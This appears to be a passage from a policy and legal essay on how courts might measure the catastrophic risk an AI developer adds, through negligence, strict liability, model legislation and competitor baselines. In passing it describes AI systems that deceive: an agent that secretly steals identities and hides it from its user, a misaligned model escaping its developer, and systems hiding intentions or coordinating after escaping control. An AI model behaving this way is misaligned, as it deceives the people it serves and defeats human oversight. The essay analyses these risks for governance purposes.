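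Testing for months instead of a week would not prevent an injury by itself. The plaintiffs would have to show that longer testing would have revealed the problem, and that OpenAI would have responded by adding safeguards, delaying the launch or withholding the model. Each response gives a different baseline, and the allegation about testing is not enough to determine which one to use.

Daily Citizen's *AI Company Rushed Safety Testing, Contributed to Teen's Death, Parents Allege*, from the advocacy group Focus on the Family, describes a more specific claim, which would be easier to assess. According to the suit, OpenAI tested GPT-4o on single harmful questions, where it scored perfectly in several categories, but not on long conversations like Adam's. Testing longer conversations is a narrower precaution than months of general testing, and it is much more clearly connected to the alleged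 failure.

The Raines also propose more direct precautions, including mandatory age verification, parental controls and automatically ending conversations about methods of self-harm (Los Angeles Times, 2025). Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* reports the family's claim that OpenAI's moderation tool gave Adam's final image a self-harm risk score of 0 percent, despite months of warning signs. An obvious precaution would be a monitor that took the earlier conversations into account.

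Plaintiffs in cases closer to catastrophe could name other measures. The table combines some of the Raines' proposals with precautions from Ramakrishnan's hypothetical cases. The last column gives a difficulty each may face under Grady's two tests.

| Precaution | What it might prevent | Likely difficulty for the plaintiff |
|---|---|---|
| Testing long conversations before release | Safeguards that weaken as a conversation continues | Showing that the developer would have acted on the results |
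| Monitoring across a user's conversations | Warning signs that no single message reveals | Showing that someone would have intervened in time |
| Stronger security for model weights | Theft by an insider or a foreign government | Showing that the thief would have failed |
| Background checks on outside testers | Misuse by someone trusted with an unreleased model | Showing that a check would have exposed the danger |
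| Supervised access instead of open release | Attacks using a freely copied model | Showing that the attacker used this model, and answering the loss to legitimate users |

A developer's existing safeguards can make it easier for a plaintiff to name a precaution the developer didn't take. In the *First Amended Complaint*, the Raines allege that OpenAI's systems tracked Adam's decline but never stopped it. If so, the missing precaution could be as small as acting on a warning that OpenAI already had. Grady (2009), in *Unavoidable Accident*, describes the general paradox that using new safety technology can make a court more likely to blame an accident on negligence. A developer with no monitoring would have no warnings to ignore, although a plaintiff could object to the lack of monitoring.

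Courts sometimes relax the requirement to prove causation. Ramakrishnan cites *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), in which Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident then happens, a jury may find that the negligence caused it. This reasoning could help a plaintiff whose case rests on missing tests, but the jury would still have no figure for how much catastrophic risk the tests would have removed.

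### When the plaintiff names no precaution

A plaintiff who can't identify an untaken precaution will often lose. The main exception is *res ipsa loquitur*, a doctrine that lets jurors infer negligence from the kind of accident that usually happens because someone was careless. Ramakrishnan proposes a version for AI that would let a jury find a developer negligent based on a clear malfunction alone, such as a model encouraging a user to commit suicide. A stronger version would require the developer to prove that it had taken reasonable care.

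Ramakrishnan suggests defining a malfunction either as behavior that would be a serious crime or intentional tort if a human did it, or as behavior that violates a clear expectation of safety. In either case, the inference is that the developer missed a serious danger that some precaution would have revealed, or knew about it and released the model anyway. The rule would help plaintiffs who cannot find an expert to testify. Many of the specialists best able to say what a developer should have done used to work for the leading AI companies, or depend on them for access to models.

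The malfunction rule works for ordinary compensation because the jury can value the plaintiff's injury without knowing exactly what a careful developer would have done. The catastrophe charge is harder to calculate, because a finding of negligence implies that reasonable care would have reduced the risk, but not by how much. In the running example, the same finding is consistent with an increment of $1.8 billion or $400 million, depending on how much of the developer's 1 percent risk would have remained under the best safeguards.

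A court could require the plaintiff to name a precaution, but only when asking for the catastrophe charge. That would keep the reasonable-care baseline but bring back the problem of finding experts. The court could instead charge the developer for the whole 1 percent unless the developer proved how much risk would have remained with reasonable care. This has some appeal, because the developer knows best what its safeguards could have achieved. But to reduce the charge, the developer would have to argue that even a careful release would have been almost as dangerous. Ramakrishnan warns that a developer that defends a dangerous release by saying it could not reduce the risk would invite punitive damages. The jury might well conclude that the developer should not have released the model at all.

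## No deployment as the baseline

If the developer should not have released the model, the baseline is a world without the release. But a developer also does other dangerous things with a model before releasing it, so the added risk depends on which of those the baseline also excludes.

### Training, internal use and release

Once a developer has trained a model, someone could steal its weights. The developer then usually uses the model internally. Ramakrishnan writes that the main aim is to speed up AI research, though developers also use models to monitor other models. Ramakrishnan also mentions a case in which internal use went wrong, when a misaligned model (one that does not behave as its developer intended) escaped from a frontier AI company and caused trouble outside it. Release adds the dangers that come from use by customers and the public.

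So far, the running example has treated the developer's 1 percent risk of a $200 billion catastrophe as the result of one decision. Suppose instead that 0.1 percentage points come from possible theft, 0.2 from internal use and 0.7 from release. Suppose also, as in the variant, that the best safeguards available on release day would have cut the total risk to 0.8 percent. The new figures in the table are invented and, as before, are based on the assumption that no rival would have created the same danger.

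| What the developer does in the baseline world | Risk in that world | Increment |
|---|---|---|
| Never trains the model | 0% | $2.0 billion |
| Trains it but locks it away | 0.1% | $1.8 billion |
| Uses it internally but never releases it | 0.3% | $1.4 billion |
| Releases it six months later, with better safeguards | 0.5% | $1.0 billion |
| Releases it to defenders first and the public later | 0.6% | $0.8 billion |
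| Releases it to everyone on the same day, with the best safeguards of the time | 0.8% | $0.4 billion |

"No deployment" could describe any of the first three rows, which differ by up to $600 million. Delay and staged release fall between those rows and careful deployment. In both cases the public still gets the model, so some of the release risk stays in the baseline, but delaying or staging the release reduces risk in a way that no safeguard available on release day could match.

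Weil described this kind of delay to Filan. If a developer thinks a release carries a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction, Weil said, it should wait six months until researchers have better tools for understanding what happens inside models. At Filan's value for a human life, the expected loss from that risk is $80 billion. If six months of research would halve the risk, the developer should wait unless the delay would cost society more than $40 billion.

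Developers already use staged release. Ramakrishnan gives the example of OpenAI, which in 2019 released the smallest version of a language model and held back larger ones because it feared misuse. More recently, Anthropic gave a powerful model to selected parties, including some responsible for critical infrastructure, before releasing it more widely. The head start lets defenders find and fix weaknesses before attackers have the same tool.

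Delaying deployment is also risky, because thieves have six more months to steal the model and employees use it during that time. A fair estimate of the risk under delay has to include both.

Using a delayed release as the baseline also makes proof of causation depend on when the injury happened. A plaintiff injured by the model in its second month on the market can easily show that a six-month delay would have prevented the injury. A plaintiff injured in the tenth month has to show that the better safeguards would have prevented it, because the developer would have released the model by then anyway. The catastrophe charge should be the same in both cases because it covers the risk the developer created by releasing early, which doesn't depend on when the plaintiff was injured.

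The plaintiff's legal claim limits the choice of baseline. Products liability applies only to the sale or distribution of a product, so, as Ramakrishnan points out, it does not cover a developer that stores its weights carelessly or causes harm through internal use. A plaintiff who relies on it can use a baseline in which the developer never released the model, but not one in which the developer never trained it. Negligence and strict liability claims can also address conduct before release, including training.

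### Abnormally dangerous activities

Strict liability leads more directly to a no-deployment baseline. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when people take reasonable care, and if it is not in common usage. Blasting is the standard example, and Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* adds the handling of nuclear waste. The Restatement (Second) treated common usage as only one of six factors.

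The first test is about the risk that remains even when the developer takes care. If a court imposes strict liability because care could not remove the danger, it would make little sense to hold the developer liable only for the danger that care could have removed. But Weil describes strict liability as limited to foreseeable harms that arise from whatever makes the activity inherently dangerous. For example, the owner of a pet tiger is strictly liable when it bites someone, but not when a visitor trips over its water bowl.

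This baseline is also easier for a court to apply. Weil argues that strict liability is easier to apply than negligence because nobody has to decide what reasonable care required in a highly technical field. Similarly, if the risk without the developer's activity is zero, the jury needs to estimate only the risk the developer created for the catastrophe charge, and not also how much would have remained with good safeguards.

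The choice of liability rule also affects who chooses the baseline. Weil explained to Filan that a judge decides whether an activity is abnormally dangerous, while a jury normally decides whether a defendant failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, the judge would therefore decide what the imagined developer gave up before the jury heard any estimates of risk. If one company trains a model, another fine-tunes it and a third deploys it, the judge would decide which of those steps were abnormally dangerous. Weil would apply ordinary negligence rules to the others.

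Weil thinks training and deploying frontier models easily passes the second test, because so few organizations can afford the computing power. The first test is more controversial. In a reply to a critic, Weil argues that reasonable care may not be enough to bring the risk below "highly significant", but concedes that calling any software project abnormally dangerous would be a "substantial doctrinal innovation". Courts that mechanically applied existing doctrine would probably not classify one that way.

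Ramakrishnan sees two further obstacles. Courts have generally refused to impose this kind of strict liability on companies that sell dangerous things, as opposed to the people who use them. In *Burkett v. Freedom Arms* (1985), a gun case, an Oregon court required the danger to be inherent in the activity, not to come from improper use. Dangerous AI capabilities are also likely to spread, and as more developers build models that have them, it becomes harder to call the activity uncommon. In April 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark predicted that open-source Chinese models would match the hacking abilities of the company's newest model within a year and a half.

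The point about sellers is strongest for misuse. It is weaker when a model deceives or attacks people on its own initiative, because nobody is misusing it. Whether the activity is common depends on how a court describes it. Using AI is common, and building models that can hack may become common, but training frontier models could remain rare as long as each new generation needs the largest computers in existence.

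Ramakrishnan also considers a narrower version of strict liability, which would cover only harm from abnormally dangerous capabilities, such as designing new pathogens. It would not cover harm from a model's ability to send emails efficiently, even if a criminal used that ability to spread malware. The line is hard to draw because Ramakrishnan sees only a difference in the degree of danger between carrying out a cyberattack on a power grid autonomously, finding flaws in sophisticated code, and finding flaws only in simple code. This version would also change the baseline from no deployment to deployment without the dangerous capability, so the added risk would leave out every other way the model could cause a catastrophe.

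### A model bill for strict liability

A legislature could settle these doctrinal questions by statute. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, published a model bill for American states, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*. The bill would declare "the development, training, and release" of a frontier model by a frontier developer to be abnormally dangerous, which would make developers strictly liable for any catastrophic harm their models caused. Because that wording covers development and training as well as release, it suggests the baseline in the first row of the table, in which the developer never trains the model.

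The bill defines catastrophic harm as any of the following:

- at least 100 deaths
- substantial physical injury or illness to at least 500 people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- more than $1 billion of property damage

Deaths and injuries can come from one event or accumulate over 12 months, and property damage also accumulates over 12 months. A frontier developer is one that has carried out a training run of more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and controls a model capable of causing harm on this scale. The draft leaves the 10²⁶ figure in brackets for each state to settle. The model must also be able to work in at least two areas of human thought, such as language and planning, which excludes tools built for a single task. The draft exempts cloud providers, end users, universities, and unaffiliated businesses that deploy or resell models, although victims could still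 sue any of these under other laws.

If several frontier developers contributed to the model, a victim could collect the full amount from any of them, and the developers would then split the cost in proportion to their contributions to the harm. A developer that released a model's weights openly would be liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes over the next five years, including those caused by models others derived from it. No developer could defend itself by arguing that the model had acted on its own.

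Because the bill applies after a catastrophe, a court would have to decide only whether the model caused the harm, without estimating any probabilities. For the same reason, the bill does little about near misses. In Weil's drug trial, 100 people became seriously ill, well below the threshold of 500. The section declaring frontier development abnormally dangerous has no such threshold, so a plaintiff in a smaller case might try to rely on it. But the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a summary of the bill, describes the activity as ultrahazardous "only when a frontier AI model causes catastrophic harm". A judge who followed the summary would reject the plaintiff's argument.

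Ramakrishnan notes that after a cyberattack, it is harder to prove which model the attacker used if the developer released the weights than if it ran the model on its own servers and kept logs. Strict liability could therefore encourage developers to release weights, which is riskier. Negligence creates the same incentive, but it also discourages open release because a jury might find it careless. The bill's open-weight rule addresses part of this problem by making the developer liable for open models for five years, but victims would still have to trace the attack to one of them.

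### Benefits that the developer does not collect

Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability is that it makes developers pay for all the harm they cause, although they receive only part of the benefit they create. In one example, a model teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to break into a cryptocurrency wallet. In another, a medical chatbot suggests a diagnosis that is plausible but wrong, and the patient dies. If developers had to pay in every such case, they might make their models less helpful to everyone.

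This could affect the decision to build a model, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a developer would use the best safeguards in the variant, leaving $1.6 billion of expected harm. It expects a profit of $1 billion, and other people would gain $3 billion that it could not collect. Building the model would do $2.4 billion more good than harm, but a developer that had to pay for all the expected harm would lose $600 million and so would not build it. If other people would gain only $300 million, building the model would do $300 million more harm than good. Strict liability would then rightly stop the developer, while a negligence rule that covered only safeguards would let it go ahead.

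Weil's answer, in a 2024 reply to an article in Lawfare by Ramakrishnan and two colleagues, is to charge developers for the risk and pay them separately for the benefits. Weil suggests grants, tax credits and prizes for the kinds of AI development that help outsiders most. Shavell argued in 2018 that strict liability combined with subsidies was in principle the right response to such benefits. In the first example, a $3 billion subsidy would persuade the developer to build the model.

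In the 2026 article, Ramakrishnan responds that a subsidy for the whole activity would not fix the many smaller decisions about how a model behaves. When someone asks about safe doses of a common medicine, the developer gets no extra subsidy if the model answers, but it could still have to pay if the person uses the answer for self-harm. To fix this, the subsidy would have to reward particular answers in particular circumstances, which no legislature is likely to attempt.

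This is a good argument against strict liability for every injury an AI model contributes to. It is weaker against a catastrophe charge, because most answers about medicine add nothing to the risk of a $200 billion disaster. The charge would mainly affect capabilities such as hacking and biological design, where the rule is meant to encourage some caution.

The calculation already includes some of the model's benefits. If the model helps defenders prevent cyberattacks, the world without it is more dangerous. Suppose its defensive uses prevent a catastrophic attack that would otherwise have had a 0.3 percent chance of happening. Then *b* is 0.3 percent, and the increment against no training falls from $2.0 billion to $1.4 billion. Better medical diagnoses don't lower the increment, because they don't reduce the risk of catastrophe.

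Geistfeld (2026) raises a different objection in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*. Many accident victims already have health insurance, so if developers buy liability insurance for the same injuries, customers pay for duplicate coverage through higher prices. That cost may exceed the value of the added safety. This objection, too, applies mostly to strict liability for ordinary injuries, since a victim's own insurer could not pay for an uninsurable catastrophe either.

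### Developers that could not pay

Ramakrishnan argues that strict liability also works badly when the possible harm exceeds everything the developer owns. A developer worth $100 billion might be able to release a model in a way that creates a 1 percent risk of $1 trillion in damage, or in a more profitable way that creates a 1 percent risk of $5 trillion. Under strict liability, its expected loss is $1 billion either way, so it has no reason to choose the safer release, even though doing so would reduce the expected damage from $50 billion to $10 billion. Under negligence, the safer release might persuade a jury that the developer took reasonable care, in which case it would keep its $100 billion. Ramakrishnan adds that negligence gives a company's lawyers a better argument for safety, because they can tell its leaders that good practice offers some protection from ruin.

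The advantage of negligence is smaller in the running example, where a $200 billion catastrophe can cost the developer at most its $5 billion in assets.

| Safety regime | Cost | Expected payment after a catastrophe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $100 million | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | $50 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | $25 million | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | $5 million | $205 million |

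Under strict liability, the developer chooses the basic regime, which has the lowest total of safety costs and expected payments, at $60 million. If a court would treat the advanced regime as reasonable care, negligence leads to a safer choice, because the developer can spend $50 million on that regime and owe nothing. But the economists' test requires the comprehensive regime here, which costs $200 million, so the developer would rather stay with the basic one. If juries were unpredictable, the developer would buy the advanced regime only if that gave it a better than 60 percent chance of escaping liability. It would never buy the comprehensive regime, because its expected payment would be only $100 million even with no safety regime at all.

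Weil's near-miss charge avoids this limit because the developer pays for the probability of the catastrophe rather than for the catastrophe itself. The charge would be $2.0 billion under the basic regime, which a company with $5 billion could pay, and $200 million under the comprehensive regime. The comprehensive regime would be worth buying if the developer expected roughly a one-in-ten chance of having to pay the charge. In the trillion-dollar example, the charge would be $10 billion for the safer way of releasing the model and $50 billion for the other, so the developer would have a reason to choose the safer one.

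Weil's second answer is compulsory insurance. Under Weil's 2024 reply, a developer could deploy a dangerous system only if it found an affordable policy or had enough capital to cover the risk itself. Insurance would make the developer start paying at deployment and give the insurer, a more cautious company, a say in whether to deploy. Weil still presented strict liability, insurance and near-miss damages as a package in a February 2026 talk (Harvard College, 2026). The Future of Life Institute's model bill contains only strict liability, so Ramakrishnan's objection applies fully to it.

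Near-miss charges give a developer adequate incentives only if near misses are likely enough, as Weil (2024) accepts in *The limits of liability*. By Weil's reckoning, punitive damages can cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss if 1,000 near misses occur for every uninsurable catastrophe, but only up to 10 times if there are 10. A developer that can pay at most $100 billion would therefore have to expect at least 50 near misses for every $5 trillion catastrophe. Near misses may well be unlikely with the systems Weil worries about most, which would hide their intentions until they could do far more damage than the system in the drug trial.

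### Calling the release itself careless

A negligence case can also lead to the no-deployment baseline if a court finds that a careful developer would not have released the model. Weil doubts that courts will find this. In a July 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan quotes, Weil argues that some failures come from behavior that current science can neither predict nor prevent, so the plaintiff has no precaution to name and negligence law "has no purchase". Weil had earlier made a similar prediction about a more ordinary danger. If OpenAI did all the standard testing and training before releasing GPT-5, Weil wrote, it would probably not be liable when someone bypassed the safeguards and used the model for an enormous internet scam, even if its engineers had known that the safeguards were unlikely to work.

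Weil gives another example in support of a Rhode Island bill, SB 358. A user tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent decides that stealing identities is the easiest way to make money, and it hides what it is doing, so the user has no reason to suspect anything. The victims may be unable to identify anything the developer should have done differently. The bill would still make the developer pay if the agent's conduct would be a tort for a human, and neither the user nor any company that modified the model intended it or could reasonably have foreseen it.

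Weil's argument relies on a distinction, which economists associate with Shavell, between level of care (how carefully a person does something) and activity level (how much of it they do). Ramakrishnan gives the example of a truck driver who takes a long route to the grocery store because it is slightly prettier. The extra miles put more pedestrians at risk, but hardly any judge would let a jury find the driver negligent for choosing that route, even for so trivial a reason. Negligence therefore controls how carefully people drive but not how far. Under strict liability, the driver would pay for harm to any pedestrian the truck hit, and so would take the long route only if the view was worth the added danger.

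Releasing a frontier model can be seen as a decision about activity (how many models to release) or about care (how to develop and release them). Ramakrishnan finds the second description more natural, because a developer that releases a model it cannot make safe is being careless. Ramakrishnan also argues that courts can find the decision negligent even if it concerns activity.

There is legal precedent for treating a complete stop as a precaution. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company violates its duty of care if it markets a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), an English case about a ball hit out of a cricket ground, Lord Reid wrote that if people could not play cricket somewhere without creating a substantial risk, they should not play it there at all.

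Ramakrishnan accepts that judges sometimes refuse to let juries consider such claims because they doubt their own competence or defer to social norms. People accept the ordinary dangers of driving, including some that are hard to justify, but Ramakrishnan sees no similar acceptance of releasing an AI system that might do serious, unpredictable harm. In the cases Ramakrishnan found, every AI developer argued that it had taken reasonable precautions, and none tried to excuse a model's dangerous behavior as impossible to predict or prevent.

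These arguments show that Weil's claim is too strong. A developer may be unable to predict how a model will fail and still know that there is a serious chance of failure, and a court applying negligence law can ask whether the developer should have deployed the model. Weil also writes that when the best available safeguards are inadequate, the responsible course may be not to deploy until they improve. Weil and Ramakrishnan disagree about whether a court would require that under negligence law.

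Weil's view is still plausible as a prediction about actual cases. The test in *Lance* is hard to meet, since few people would say that a frontier model is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan's most convincing examples are models that encourage a teenager's suicide or steal someone's property. A court could be more hesitant if a terrorist misused a model that was working as intended. Ramakrishnan notes that courts have not required car dealers to check whether customers have driver's licenses, and thinks judges may need to dismiss many misuse claims early so that fear of liability does not keep useful models off the market. The more readily judges dismiss these claims, the less often negligence will lead to a no-deployment baseline in cases of catastrophic misuse.

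### When reasonable care means not releasing

Under the Hand formula, the reasonable-care baseline becomes a no-deployment baseline when the burden of withholding the model is less than the expected harm that withholding it would prevent. The burden is everything that the developer, its customers and the rest of the world would lose by not having the model.

In the table at the start of this section, a careful release on the same day leaves a risk of 0.8 percent, and internal use without release leaves 0.3 percent. Withholding the model would therefore reduce expected harm by 0.5 percent of $200 billion, or $1.0 billion. If the release was worth less than that to everyone combined, after paying for the safeguards, reasonable care required withholding the model, and the developer with the basic regime owes $1.4 billion. If the release was worth more, reasonable care required only the best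 safeguards, and the developer owes $0.4 billion. A developer that used the best safeguards would owe $1.0 billion in the first case and nothing in the second.

A complete ban on release is harder to justify if the developer could have delayed the release instead. Suppose the release was worth $4 billion, and waiting six months would have reduced that by $300 million but lowered the risk from 0.8 to 0.5 percent, a reduction worth $600 million. Reasonable care then required the wait. Never releasing the model would have reduced expected harm by only another $400 million and sacrificed the remaining $3.7 billion. The right baseline is therefore the delayed release, and the increment is $600 million. Reasonable care would have ruled out release altogether only if the delayed release was worth less than $400 million, or if waiting would not have made the model safer and the immediate release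 was worth less than $1.0 billion.

A jury would struggle to decide which of these cases applied. It would have to value everything the model did for everyone, and a modest disagreement about that value could change the charge by $1.0 billion. Ramakrishnan argues that the uses of frontier models are too varied and unpredictable for a government to set subsidies according to their benefits. A jury weighing those benefits against the risk would face the same problem. Ramakrishnan replies that courts regularly judge whether a product's remaining danger made it unreasonable to sell, however complicated the science. But those judgments usually concern something like a single drug, with a limited set of uses and patients.

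Negligence and strict liability may lead to different baselines even when a court finds the release careless. If the developer acted reasonably in training the model and using it internally, the risks from those activities remain in the baseline, and the increment is $1.4 billion, not $2.0 billion. To recover the other $600 million, the plaintiff would have to show that the training was careless, which is harder because the developer knew less about the model before it existed. Strict liability for "development, training, and release" includes that $600 million automatically. It would also make a developer liable for the residual risk of a model that was well worth releasing, which negligence would never do, even on Ramakrishnan's broad view.

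## When rivals would have released a similar model

Every figure so far depends on the assumption that no other company would have created the same danger. That assumption is often false. When a rival would have released a similar model, the baseline probability *b* is above zero even if the developer had trained nothing.

Suppose that the whole 1 percent risk in the running example comes from people using the model to carry out a catastrophic attack. A rival offers an equally capable model with equally weak safeguards, and would do so whatever the developer did. If the developer had withheld its model or guarded it better, a share *s* of the attacks this prevented would have gone ahead with the rival's model. The increment becomes

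N = (1 − *s*) × (*p* − *b*₀) × *H*,

where *b*₀ is the baseline risk with the rival left out. The table uses an invented figure of 60 percent for *s*.

| Baseline | Increment with the rival left out | Increment with the rival counted |
|---|---|---|
| No deployment | $2.0 billion | $800 million |
| Reasonable care (comprehensive regime) | $1.8 billion | $720 million |

Counting the rival's release lowers either figure by more than $1 billion, while choosing between no deployment and reasonable care as the baseline changes it by at most $200 million.

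### Baselines with and without existing AI

AI developers face the same choice when they assess their own models. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Chen and Alaga, 2025) separates two kinds of baseline. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI, such as one with only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. Chen and Alaga reviewed developers' safety policies and found them inconsistent about which baseline they use.

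A pre-AI baseline excludes all AI models, while the no-deployment baseline excludes only one developer's model and leaves open what everyone else does. The pre-AI baseline suits misuse best, because people could attempt cyberattacks or try to build biological weapons before language models existed. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) starts from the risk of such misuse without language models, estimated largely from historical rates and case studies, and then adds the models' contribution. It treats loss of control differently, because no AI system can escape human control in a world without AI.

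*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that an open model adds very little risk if it only reproduces capabilities that people can already get cheaply elsewhere. A post-AI baseline accounts for this, whereas a comparison with 2023 would attribute to the model dangers that its developer could not have removed by keeping it private.

But a post-AI baseline moves with every release. Suppose that each new model, from whichever company, adds 0.1 percentage points to the risk of a $200 billion catastrophe. Measured against the models already available, each release adds $200 million of expected harm. After ten releases, expected harm has risen by $2 billion, but none of the individual comparisons shows that total. Chen and Alaga warn that every model can look safe in this way while the total risk becomes unacceptable. They recommend that developers state which baseline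 they use and prepare to reduce the total risk before it gets that high.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could let total risk grow exponentially. It also points out that a company can quickly withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but nobody can effectively withdraw one whose weights are public. A closed rival model is therefore a less permanent part of the baseline than an open one. If the rival would probably have withdrawn its model after the first serious misuse, attackers could have relied on it only briefly.

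*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) finds it unclear whether a baseline with current AI should include the developer's own earlier models. A company deciding whether its next release is safe has reason to include them, because they already exist. But if a court included them when setting a charge, a developer that had carelessly released one dangerous model could pay less for the next.

### Company policies that refer to competitors

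Some AI companies publish safety frameworks that set out how they will manage severe risks. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, October 2025), a survey published by the nonprofit Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), found that at least six of the thirteen organizations with published frameworks referred, openly or by implication, to risk relative to competitors' models.

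| Company and version | What the company could do or would measure |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Lower its safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold without equivalent ones |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Adjust its safeguards if another developer released a system with dangerous capabilities and no comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Relax security for a model no more capable than public models with weaker security |
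| Meta, February 2025 | Treat a model as critical only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without that particular model |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Consider what a model adds to existing tools, including open-weight models |
| Amazon, February 2025 | Consider what a model adds to public research and existing tools |

Only the first three clauses explicitly allow weaker safeguards. OpenAI attached the most conditions. Before weakening its safeguards, it would have to rigorously confirm that the rival's system existed and lacked comparable safeguards, and then judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

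Meta's test gives an odd result when two companies release similar models. If either model alone would be enough for the attack, the attack would still occur if one of them had not been released, so neither is critical under the test. Williams and colleagues add that it is unclear how Meta applies the test in practice.

Anthropic's clause has changed the most. In 2023 the company reserved the right to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. In 2024 it broadened this to the version in the table. In February 2026 it rewrote the whole policy. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the company used to commit to strong future safeguards, which it could weaken if competitors did not match them, but now starts with weaker commitments and will add stronger ones if competitors do so or if it has a clear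 lead. It kept the safeguards already in place.

Williams and Freund think it is better to be honest about such limits than to retain a promise the company would not honor. Zvi Mowshowitz describes the change more harshly in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writing that Anthropic no longer promises to hold back a potentially unsafe model if someone else has released one first.

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* keeps this structure. If Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model and clearly leads its competitors, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. If every competitor with a highly capable model can make such an argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall reduction in risk. If neither condition holds, Anthropic does not promise to delay, but says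 it would strongly consider it.

Anthropic can also cite the danger from other companies' systems as part of its justification for going ahead. It must then publish what it knows about competitors' capabilities and safeguards and explain how the comparison affected its decision. If the comparison plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must approve the risk report.

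The first of these reports, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), gives two measures. "Marginal" risk is what the company's systems add to the risk from other developers' systems. "Absolute" risk is the risk the whole industry would create if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. The absolute measure prevents a company from excusing its conduct by pointing to a worse developer. But it would not work as a legal charge, because it would make one company pay for risks that arise only if others copy it. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the August 2026 report again covered both measures.

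The policy also contains a fixed baseline. Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons depends on whether a model could replace experts whom a team would otherwise have to recruit, and the policy gives a world with only the best models of 2023 as an example of "otherwise". Anthropic may therefore justify releasing a model by reference to present conditions even though it measures the model's capability against past ones.

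### Whether attackers would have switched

OpenAI, and Anthropic in its 2025 policy, defended their clauses by arguing that stronger safeguards on one model achieve little when an equally capable model lacks them. To use that argument, a company must show that the rival's model is dangerous enough, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that lowering its own safeguards to match would not meaningfully raise the total risk. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can do this reliably. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not yet determined whether the model had definitely passed the relevant threshold. Companies know much less about competitors' models, and they have a commercial reason to conclude that a competitor is careless.

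A court could order the rival to produce documents and so might learn more than the developer knew. But N depends on what the developer knew or should have known at the time. A developer that only guessed that its rivals were worse would have a weak argument for a discount, even if the guess later proved correct.

Williams and colleagues identify three conditions for the total risk from misuse to stay the same when one company lowers its safeguards to a rival's level. Attackers must know about the rival's dangerous model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using the two models together. The researchers call the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold.

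These conditions help determine *s*. Suppose 80 percent of the risk comes from attackers who know that the rival's model would serve their purpose, and three quarters of that group would switch. Then *s* is 60 percent, as in the first table, and the no-deployment increment is $800 million. Attackers who would not switch might never have heard of the rival's model, or might lack the computers and skill to run it. A terrorist could well choose a famous model over a more dangerous but obscure one.

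The increment can rise again if people use the models together. One model might be better at planning an attack and the other at writing the code. If such combinations add another 0.1 percentage points to the risk, and none of that added risk would exist without the developer's model, the increment rises by $200 million to $1.0 billion. A model can therefore add substantial risk even if it is no more dangerous than its rival.

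A developer that argues "someone else would have done it" also has to say when, because it adds the full risk until the rival's model appears. Even if Jack Clark is right about how soon open-source models will catch up, there could be a long period without a substitute. Suppose the developer's 1 percent risk is spread evenly over three years and the rival's model appears halfway through. The developer adds the whole 0.5 percent for the first 18 months and 40 percent of the other 0.5 percent for the second 18 months. The increment is then 0.7 percent of $200 billion, or $1.4 billion.

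### Accidents and loss of control

Williams and colleagues argue that accident risks grow with the number of people exposed, because ordinary users, unlike attackers, do not seek out the model with the weakest safeguards. If a developer improves a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice, its customers will not switch to a competitor's chatbot to get worse advice. When a second company lowers its safeguards to match the first, its own users face a new danger.

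In the formula, *s* is then close to zero under the reasonable-care baseline. It could still be high under the no-deployment baseline, as when the company in Weil's drug trial would have bought a rival's equally deceptive system. But if the developer had supplied its system with a better monitor, the company would have had no reason to switch to a worse one.

The argument for lower safeguards applies even less well to loss of control. Williams and colleagues give the example of a model with a 1 percent chance of escaping human control. A second such model would roughly double the risk. If both escaped, they might also exchange code and strategies, which would make them harder to stop than either one alone.

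The risk from each extra developer does become small when the others are already very likely to cause the catastrophe. Imagine three developers, each with an 80 percent chance of building an AI system powerful enough to kill everyone. The first to succeed decides the outcome, because its system will stop any later ones. Whichever developer that is, there is only a 10 percent chance that it has made its system safe. With *n* developers working independently, the probability of catastrophe is

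(1 − 0.2ⁿ) × 0.9.

| Number of developers | Total risk | Risk added by the latest arrival |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 72 points |
| 2 | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| 3 | 89.28% | 2.88 points |

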